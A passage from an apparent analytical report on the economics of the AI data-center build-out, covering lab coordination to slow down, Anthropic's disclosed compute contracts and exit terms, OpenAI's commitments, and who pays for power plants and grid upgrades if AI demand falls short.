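In September 2026 the leading developers behaved like companies trying to get out of such a game. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, even if it meant less growth. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that the leading startups could in theory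 slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

Past spending still affects how much a truce is worth. If each company in the example has irrevocably committed a share *s* of the capital charge of 8, holding back leaves it with 5 − 8*s*, while finishing leaves it with 3. Once *s* passes a quarter, both would rather finish, even if they trusted each other completely. An agreement about facilities that neither has begun to pay for would still be worth 2 a year to each. Rivalry and momentum can therefore reinforce each other, because companies sign contracts early for fear of being late, and the contracts then give them less reason to stop together. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* includes a December 2025 remark by Amodei that describes the first half of that loop. He said that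 competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things" when nobody knows when the revenue will come.

### Keeping old data centers open and paying for new ones

Other skeptics accept that sunk costs lead companies to keep operating the assets they already have, but argue that this doesn't explain scaling, which requires adding more.

In the earlier example, the owner of a facility earning 7 keeps it open but would not build another like it. The first facility also cannot fund a second, because its surplus of 3 is less than the 8 needed to repay the people who financed it.

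Continued scaling needs that second facility and many more. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, which is a scenario derived from analysts' expectations of Nvidia's sales and not a forecast, yearly AI capital expenditure rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Any continued expansion requires new money every year, and more of it has to come from outside investors as the hyperscalers' free cash flow shrinks. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, cites estimates that private loans to AI-related companies have passed $200 billion. A new lender has no earlier losses to recover and can refuse, although a lender with loans outstanding might lend more to protect those loans.

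Amodei has described how the full cost of compute limits a company that is still deciding how much to buy. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his reasoning that Anthropic could in theory justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year if its revenue kept growing tenfold annually, but that nothing could save it from bankruptcy if revenue then reached only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore buys less than its growth rate would suggest. Rivals presumably threatened Anthropic at least as much as they threatened Meta, but Anthropic had a much smaller existing business to absorb a mistake.

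Share prices offer a little support for distinguishing between running existing data centers and building more. On the first trading day after the labs called for a slower pace, chip makers' shares were hit hardest by the selling, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Erik Kratz, an investment manager, told Reuters that suppliers were more exposed than hyperscalers if models improved more slowly. That is what one would expect if finished data centers keep earning money while orders for new equipment fall. But this was only one day's trading, and hyperscalers also have large businesses that do not depend on AI.

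If growth depends on expected returns, it can also end when expectations change. Chris Wood, head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted in October 2026 that cheap Chinese models would take business from American ones and destroy much of the capital invested in them. Porat called it illogical to say that Alphabet was short of capacity and yet could not earn a return on it. Her reply is incomplete, because a facility can be full and still lose money for its investors, as the one earning 7 does. Google Cloud's results are better evidence that Alphabet can earn a return. In the second quarter its revenue rose 82% and its operating profit more than tripled, to $8.8 billion. However, that profit did not yet reflect most of the $44.9 billion that Alphabet invested in the same quarter, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years.

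Investors' expectations can drive building even if they turn out to be wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that revenue supports a substantial part of the value of AI companies, particularly the largest infrastructure suppliers, but that some private developers and speculative data center projects look like bubbles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction in September 2026, when he expressed confidence in OpenAI's own plans but called some new compute-rental companies "unsustainable silliness" because they lacked the revenue or a buyer.

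Supporters of the momentum view dispute the claim that every round of growth needs a fresh decision, because companies made some of those decisions years in advance by signing contracts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease for ten times the capacity that Thinking Machines announced. To the extent that a tenant cannot escape such a lease, part of the growth of the next few years is already committed and will continue even if expected revenue falls. But contracts guarantee growth only up to the orders already signed. If companies lost faith in scaling, the momentum view predicts that construction would continue for some years, while the expected-returns view predicts that companies would cancel what they could and order little more.

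### Capital that wears out or finds another use

Another argument against lock-in is that much of the capital is short-lived or reusable. Companies replace AI chips, their largest expense, after a few years. Pichai has argued that even if Alphabet overinvested, the infrastructure would be widely useful to the company. If both points are correct, past spending gives owners only a weak reason to resist a change of method, and that reason gets weaker as the equipment ages unless they replace it.

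Those who see momentum expect owners to sustain it by replacing aging chips, because otherwise they will lose customers to competitors with newer ones. An owner also has an advantage over a newcomer because it already has a building and grid connection. Suppose chips account for 6 of the capital charge of 8, and the building and grid connection for the other 2. Replacing the chips is worthwhile at any revenue above 10, while a new site needs more than 12. At a revenue of 11, companies would keep renewing their existing data centers without adding any. Long-lived buildings and power supplies can therefore keep the amount of compute from shrinking, but they do not by themselves make it grow.

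### What the evidence has to settle

The two explanations point to different policies. If rivalry drives the build-out, a rule that binds every competitor would remove the main obstacle to a slowdown. If commitments drive it, the same rule could leave companies with payments they cannot meet, and governments would also have to deal with the leases, loans and power contracts. Which explanation is right may differ from company to company, and it depends on five disputed matters.

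- How firm are the contracts? If companies can cancel or renegotiate cheaply, they are still free to abandon much of the growth planned for the next few years.
- How much of the capital could serve another use? Owners lose little from a new training method if their chips, buildings and power supplies suit it.
- Would a slowdown leave data centers idle? If serving existing models keeps them busy at good prices, their owners can go on paying lenders and landlords through a pause.
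- Who would defend the assets politically? Suppliers and lenders may fight limits on construction, while households worried about electricity bills might support them.
- What does the risk of stranded assets do? It could frighten investors away from further expansion, or it could lead companies and governments to spend more in order to avoid the losses.

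## How firmly the companies are bound to pay

Companies usually keep the terms of their compute contracts private. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had to disclose many of its own when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and it added more detail on 2 and 10 November. These filings are the fullest account so far of how much a company could still decline to pay, and of how the obligations run from an AI lab to the cloud providers, landlords and chip makers behind it.

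### What makes a promise to pay binding

Suppose a take-or-pay contract sets a minimum of $10 billion a year and the buyer needs only $7 billion worth of compute. The buyer still pays $10 billion, so it would save nothing by cutting its use to $5 billion, and it could use another $3 billion worth at no extra charge. A company with such a contract that stopped training new models would still pay for the compute that the training would have used, and its researchers could point out that the next training run would not add to the compute bill.

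Prepayment commits a buyer more firmly, because the buyer can't recover the money unless the contract provides for a refund. A right to terminate weakens that commitment, since a buyer that can leave on 90 days' notice can avoid paying for anything beyond the next three months, even when the contract runs for years.

A guarantee is another company's promise to pay if the buyer can't. The buyer owes as much as before, but the supplier and its lenders have someone else to collect from. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract held by a company that houses its computers, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

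### Anthropic's main cloud contracts

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describe the terms on which Anthropic buys from its main cloud providers.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
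| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to some point in 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums totaling $276.2 billion. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. That is half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

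These suppliers earn revenue from each block of capacity only after they have built it, powered it and handed it over. A late delivery therefore gives Anthropic a better chance of getting out of its commitment to pay than any change in its own plans.

The same is true of much of what Anthropic classes as flexible. In the 2 November filing, it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $213.8 billion, or 24%, could be terminated or depended on conditions. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of that filing, lists some of the conditions. Nscale, a company that rents out compute, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. Lambda, a similar company, has to secure a lease on a building, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if it fails. These conditions release Anthropic if a supplier can't build, but they don't let it cancel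 just because it no longer wants the capacity.

The SpaceX contracts probably make up little of the $213.8 billion. Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, whereas a year of SpaceX's capacity at the full rate would cost $37 billion.

### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic left its overall total blank in October, so reporters assembled their own. On the day of the filing, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported at least $475 billion, rising to as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542–567 billion. Five days before the filing, *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) had broken down the $750 billion by supplier, using a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, and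 on 10 November it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases: about $269 billion in minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, and about $85 billion to Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion committed to several providers, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity on Google's own AI chips, for delivery in 2028 to 2031 |
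| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases, including, in the draft, up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including data center leases, as of 30 September and signed since |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as updated on 10 November |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion, an estimated $451.2 billion, is payments on leases that had not begun by 30 September. Anthropic left the later capacity on Google's chips out of its table of commitments because the price and quantity are still uncertain. Including it would take the total past $1 trillion. The $475 billion figure is too high, because it counts the SpaceX contracts at their maximum even though Anthropic can soon leave them.

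Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed a deal for the $417 billion on 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly a misreading. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments on that date and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. Together they come to about a quarter of $417 billion. Anthropic also signed its largest contracts on other dates, with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April. The audited accounts in the prospectus end on 31 December 2025, so Forlini may have mistaken the balance sheet date for a contract date.

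Anthropic took on nearly nine-tenths of these obligations in the first ten and a half months of 2026, so if contracts lock the company into scaling, they have mostly done so within a year.

### When the bills arrive

The contracts last from one to 20 years. Chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, and some arrangements for power and buildings run for 20. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

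On that schedule, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, then drop to about $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If revenue stayed at that level, it would cover less than three-fifths of the $117 billion, before salaries or any other cost. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

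It has time to do so, because at the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together these were about twice the following year's payments, even before it sold shares in November. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That leaves room for growth to fall somewhat short of expectations, but a long pause across the industry might be worse than the scenario assumes.

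Customers have promised Anthropic much less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business at the end of June. Anthropic then had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, about 25 times as much.

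Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancelable, multiyear contracts with a minimum spend. If this succeeds, its own debts will be safer. It would also pass take-or-pay terms on to ordinary businesses, giving them a reason to use AI for more of their work.

### Who owes whom

A business pays Anthropic to use Claude, and Anthropic pays a cloud provider for the compute. The provider pays chip makers, builders and landlords, and the landlords use the rent to repay their lenders. Anthropic owns little of the equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while at the end of June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. The companies that own the assets can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

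Cloud providers sell much of this capacity before it exists. Their backlog is the value of what customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, more than double what it was nine months earlier. Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of it. A backlog like this reduces the risk that nobody will want a provider's data centers, but increases the provider's exposure to a single customer being unable to pay.

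Two of the suppliers Anthropic owes money to also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more, though it can defer some of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity. Amazon's terms reward expansion, since Anthropic would lose access to the remaining money if it stopped taking on capacity. The risk in Google's terms is that Google could hold back funds when revenue is weak and Anthropic needs them most.

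Broadcom goes further and lets Anthropic defer its rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for leased chips. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic can avoid paying this rent in cash when money is short, but it then owes more and needs higher revenue to repay the debt.

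### What it costs to stay flexible

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the clearest case of a large contract that the buyer can leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that SpaceX published in June with those that Anthropic published in October. Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and after three months either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The later agreements kept the 90-day clause, but neither company could use it before January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other.

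Anthropic could therefore exit both contracts by the end of May 2027. From October 2026 until then, it would pay at most about $25 billion, roughly a fifth of the headline $120.5 billion. Once it can give notice on both contracts, it will be committed at any time to about $9 billion in further payments.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company asked for the short term. SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It was confident enough of demand to want to be able to leave. According to its accounts, its cloud contracts typically last three years and have the same 90-day exit, so Reflection's agreement to pay SpaceX through 2029 may be less firm than it looks.

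Anthropic's ability to exit is a financial risk for SpaceX. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still own the chips and have to repay any money it had borrowed to buy them.

Buyers also pay more for short-term contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in that quarter, and told investors that it costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss mainly to this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The company had made a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Long contracts are cheaper because the buyer takes on the risk that demand will fall short.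 Anthropic intends to replace its short-term compute with long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open, which would lower its costs but commit it more firmly to paying them.

### OpenAI's contracts and Nvidia's changing promises

Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of commitments. In November 2026, AIStockWire, which keeps a tracker for investors, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts for computing power. The tracker leaves out data center leases to avoid double counting, and Altman's figure may have included plans that never became contracts, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI has backed out of anything.

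About $688 billion of OpenAI's $730.4 billion in commitments is with three suppliers: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. The Amazon figure is the $248 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed together, minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Public documents do not disclose whether OpenAI can cancel any of these three commitments. It can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion, which is with the chip maker Cerebras and CoreWeave, which rents out compute.

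AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts it counts, so any estimate of how firmly the whole industry is committed depends on OpenAI's undisclosed terms.

Promises that companies have announced but not signed have proved much less firm than signed ones. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but the investment was later reduced to $30 billion. Nvidia's guarantee for a data center project in Ohio, meant to protect lenders, also shrank from as much as $250 billion to under $120 billion.

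Both cases are reasons to discount headline figures. They are weaker evidence that a company could escape a signed minimum, because Nvidia's investment was a stated intention and the company had not yet bound itself to the full amount.

### Lead times and points at which to stop

The research group Epoch AI points out that the longer a data center takes to plan and build, the earlier the company has to decide, and the more capacity is already on its way when circumstances change. But it also notes that companies often build large projects in steps, and each step gives them a chance to stop.

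Anthropic's practice illustrates both effects. The company arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so if it had decided in early December 2026 to stop expanding, new capacity would have kept arriving until between December 2027 and June 2028. Under its newer approach, Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and houses them in dedicated buildings that partners run. It secures the buildings early and puts off the larger commitment to chips until it knows better what it needs.

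The earlier data center example shows how much that order of decisions matters. A company needs to expect revenue above 12 to start a new site, but only above 10 to order chips for a building it already has to pay for. Once it has committed to the chips as well, and if nobody else would take them, it keeps the site running at any revenue above 4. If expected revenue fell to 9, a company that had committed only to the building would leave it empty or lease it to somebody else, while one that had also ordered the chips would still run the site.

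A company therefore takes on most of its binding commitments when it orders chips, and a slowdown that took effect before the order could save most of the cost. By then, a supplier's lenders may already have spent money on the building. The long power contracts for some of Anthropic's sites would also continue, and they will outlast several generations of chips.

### How far the contracts hold in a pause

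Anthropic classified about $682 billion of the $895.4 billion in its early November total as neither open to termination nor conditional. The contracts require Anthropic to pay for compute but don't dictate how it uses that compute, so it could stop developing more capable models and use the capacity to serve existing ones. The pressure against a pause comes from the revenue growth needed to make the payments, and for Anthropic it is moderate in 2027 and severe from 2028 to 2030.

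How easily a lab could get out of its contracts also depends on whether other labs are pausing. When compute is scarce, a supplier can resell what one customer no longer wants, so a lab that paused alone might persuade its suppliers to release it at a modest cost. If every lab paused together, none would need to fear falling behind, but suppliers would have few other buyers and therefore a strong reason to hold the labs to their contractual minimums.

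Even then, a supplier can collect only what its customer has. Suppose a lab owes its supplier 10 a year but can pay only 6. If the supplier could rent the capacity to another customer for 8, it would take the capacity back. If it could get only 3, it would do better to accept the 6 and keep the lab in business.

Anthropic's suppliers have another reason to be lenient, because they own part of the company. Seven of them bought $26.0 billion of its shares at the November offering, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that convert into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price, more than the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic owes it over ten years. Amazon would be unwise to ruin Anthropic to enforce that contract. But it would also lose a great deal if a pause cut the value of the shares, so it might grant easier terms and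 still oppose the pause.

Renegotiating a contract changes who bears a loss but doesn't remove it. If Anthropic pays less, a cloud provider or a landlord receives less, and the money already spent on chips and buildings remains sunk whoever owns them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have other businesses that could absorb such a loss for years. Smaller companies that borrowed against one or two customers' promises to pay could not, and their lenders would be the first affected if those customers paid less than they promised.

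## Who pays for power plants and grid lines if demand falls short

Power plants and transmission lines outlast everything else in the build-out. Companies replace chips after a few years, but a new gas plant can run for about 30 years and a transmission line for longer. Few data center owners sign electricity contracts that long. If AI demand falls short, someone else has to pay for the plant's remaining years. In much of the United States, that means the utility's other customers, or ratepayers.

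### How a data center gets electricity

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can supply it. If they can't, the utility designs new ones and, in states where it owns power plants, asks the state regulator for permission to build. The customer may pay outright for equipment that nobody else will use, such as a substation on its own land. The utility finances the rest and recovers the cost through its rates.

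Regulators usually set rates so that customers pay, each year,

*O* + *D* + *r* × *B*.

Here *O* is the asset's operating cost, *D* is depreciation (one year's share of the construction cost), *B* is the part of the construction cost that customers have not yet repaid, and *r* is the return the regulator allows investors. A utility's profit comes from the last term, so it gains by building more. Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* describes data centers as a significant opportunity for utilities to earn more.

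If a large customer leaves, the regulator normally spreads the unpaid balance *B* over the remaining customers, unless it finds that the utility mismanaged the investment.

A data center owner can instead sign a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output for a set number of years. If an independent producer owns the plant, that company and its lenders bear the loss when the buyer fails and market prices are low. Ratepayers owe nothing for the plant, although they may have paid more for electricity while data centers were competing with them for it.

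Some developers generate power on site. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, ordered PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to offer new grid services for data centers built beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center that gets most of its power on site could buy a less reliable grid service and so avoid paying for expensive upgrades.

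Leaving the grid costs more. Larry Hand, a vice president of the Louisiana utility Entergy, told regulators in August 2025 that Meta might need twice as much generating capacity to power its data center reliably without the grid, according to a Louisiana Public Service Commission transcript (2025). Entergy wanted Meta's business, so Hand had a reason to stress the cost, but a site without a grid connection does need its own spare generators.

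### What Meta could leave behind in Louisiana

Meta is building a data center called Hyperion in northeastern Louisiana. In August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy build three gas plants to serve it (*Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*, 2025). The plants total 2,262 megawatts (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025).

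Hand put the power plants' cost at $3.2 billion and said Meta's 15-year contract would expire in 2041. The plants have a working life of 30 years, according to The Hayride's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026). Hand said that if Meta did not renew, other customers would inherit "half paid for generators".

Repaying $3.2 billion in equal parts over 30 years takes $107 million a year, which also leaves $1.6 billion after 15 years. But that assumes the plants run for all 15 years of the contract. Hand also said they would take three to four years to build, so they should open in 2028 or 2029 and will have run for only 12 or 13 years by 2041. The balance would also be larger if Meta paid in level installments, as on a mortgage, because the early installments go mostly to interest.

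| Assumption about repayment | Left unrecovered in 2041 |
|---|---|
| Equal repayments for 15 of 30 years | $1.6 billion |
| Equal repayments that begin in 2028 or 2029 | $1.8–1.9 billion |
| Level installments for 15 of 30 years, at 7% interest | $2.35 billion |

The commissioners approved a settlement, filed with Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), under which Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments and credit them to customers later. Money that Meta pays before the plants open could therefore cover part of the gap. The parties kept the schedule confidential, so the public cannot check Hand's figure. If $1.6 billion remained and the allowed return were 7%, ratepayers would owe about $219 million plus operating costs in the first year after Meta left, and slightly less each year after that.

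Ratepayers have more protection if Meta leaves early than if it leaves on time. Meta signed the contract through a subsidiary, Laidley, which owes an undisclosed termination fee if it ends the contract early. Meta guarantees Laidley's obligations. Neither the fee nor the guarantee protects ratepayers after the contract expires. The settlement treats the plants as resources for all of Entergy's customers and entitles the company to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spent on building them. Commissioners did not approve Meta's contract, and they can still disallow costs they find imprudent. Entergy's shareholders would therefore lose money if the company managed the project badly, but not just because Meta left.

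How much of the $1.6 billion would be a real loss depends on whether other customers need the plants. Hand argued that they would, because by 2041 about 17,000 megawatts of gas plants in Louisiana and neighboring states will be 30 to 40 years old, and another 10,000 megawatts will be over 55. Entergy's resource plan for its own customers, which the settlement cites, assumed a smaller need, for two large gas plants and two smaller ones between 2041 and 2044. The three plants would have half their lives left and could replace most of those, so the loss might be small.

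In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more plants, bringing the total to ten. If demand falls short, it would be harder to find a use for ten plants than for three. Fortune (2026) reported that the ten would have 7.5 gigawatts of capacity and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. S&P Global puts the cost of the seven new plants, which account for 5.2 gigawatts, at $12.9 billion. Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted against the first three plants, said that all ten come with payment plans of 15 to 20 years, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026).

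If the new plants also last 30 years, between $4.3 billion and $6.5 billion of their cost would remain when those payments end. With the first three plants included, the total is roughly $6–8 billion. Entergy's plan for the early 2040s had room for only four plants, so several of the ten could be surplus unless demand in the state grows for other reasons.

Entergy describes the new plants as "paid for by Meta", and Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026) reports $2.65 billion in savings for customers. But the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group, warns in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that ratepayers are liable for stranded assets if AI demand falls short. Cathy Kunkel, who wrote the IEEFA report, testified in the first case for two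 groups that opposed Entergy's plans. The two accounts could both be correct, since Meta might pay all the costs due during its contract and still leave a large unpaid balance on the plants when the contract ends.

Rising construction costs would add to that balance. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the first three plants is already over its original budget. Hand said Meta's minimum bills would rise to reflect such overruns. That would protect ratepayers until 2041, but a more expensive plant leaves more to repay afterwards.

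Commissioners plan to vote on the seven additional plants on 16 December 2026, under a fast-track procedure designed to take no more than eight months. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the procedure without telling the public.

### Ohio's standard terms for data centers

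Entergy negotiated with Meta individually. Other utilities use a large-load tariff, which sets the same terms for every very large customer. One of the best-known belongs to AEP Ohio, part of American Electric Power. The company delivers electricity but does not own power plants, because Ohio has opened generation to competition. Its tariff therefore protects other customers from paying for unused lines and substations, but not for unused plants.

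Ohio's regulator ordered the tariff in July 2025, adopting a settlement that it called a "well-balanced package", according to PUCO (2025). It rejected a rival settlement with data center backing, as EPRI notes. The terms cover new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The law firm Vorys summarizes the main ones:

- The customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it has reserved, whether or not it uses it. The previous maximum was 65%.
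- The contract allows up to four years for the site to reach full power, and then lasts at least eight more.
- A customer that leaves early can pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges, subject to some restrictions.
- Customers without strong credit ratings and ample cash have to post more collateral.

The minimum share of reserved capacity that a customer must pay for rises with the size of the site. Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data center tariff*, a customer that reserves 50 megawatts pays for at least 36.25 megawatts, or 72.5%. One that reserves 200 megawatts pays for at least 170, or 85%, even if it uses only 50. If another data center wants more power, a customer that needs less can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity there and avoid some or all of the exit fee on that part.

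Before the tariff, developers had expressed interest in more than 30 gigawatts. When they had to pay for a formal study, they submitted requests for 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

AEP Ohio presents the decline as a success. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, that the original figure was inflated. If so, the tariff mostly removed requests that would never have become data centers. That is still useful, because a utility that believed those requests could have built far too much. The original requests came to about three times the peak demand of AEP Ohio's existing customers, and the signed contracts alone come to more than half of that peak.

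Some developers may also have moved elsewhere. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the terms could drive investment to other states. The fall in requests could include both projects that moved and projects that were never serious, and the totals don't distinguish between them. Developers will gain less by moving as similar terms spread. AEP (2025) reported that its new tariffs in several jurisdictions required commitments of up to 12 years or more and minimum payments above 80%.

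### Federal and state rules in late 2026

States regulate the electricity rates that households and businesses pay, and some, such as Louisiana, also decide which plants a utility may build. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission, which gives it some authority over how data centers connect to the grid. In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the commission to consider new rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts, according to FERC.

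On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their own terms, rather than writing a single national rule. The orders cover five kinds of reform, as Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* explains, and exclude utilities that don't belong to a regional operator. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) lists protecting ratepayers among FERC's aims. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted.

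PJM proposed cutting power at times to large users that had not arranged new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

On 16 November, grid operators filed new proposals with FERC for connecting large electricity users to the grid. PJM wants to study requests from power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Other operators propose rules for data centers that can reduce their use or bring their own generation (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The title of Patel's (2026) survey, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, suggests that the proposals differ substantially. Even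 if FERC accepts all of them, a state commission will still decide who pays for a power plant that a utility built for a customer that has left.

State rules vary widely. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved terms for large customers of Dominion, the state's biggest utility. From 2027, these customers will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the delivery capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to help pay for their connections, and allows the grid operator to cut their supply in an emergency.

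Disputes over individual contracts continue. In August 2026 Microsoft complained to FERC that data center agreements in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers, according to Utility Dive. In a separate case, a developer accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data center.

### Which power assets would find other buyers

A gas turbine is easy to resell before it is installed, because utilities use the same models for ordinary customers. Entergy chose the supplier of its first Louisiana turbines from bids that its sister company had collected for a plant in Texas. Entergy had already ordered the turbines and fixed the price by the August 2025 vote. Buyers commit this early because turbines are scarce. The later plants cost $12.9 billion for 5.2 gigawatts, or about $2.5 million per megawatt, compared with $1.4 million for the first three. Scarcity probably explains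 part of the increase, and it also means that a company could find a buyer for a turbine it had ordered but no longer wanted.

A finished gas plant can't be moved, but it can sell power to anyone on the same grid. Fuel is most of its running cost, and an idle plant burns none, so a surplus plant is cheap to keep in reserve. Its owner may still struggle to recover the construction cost.

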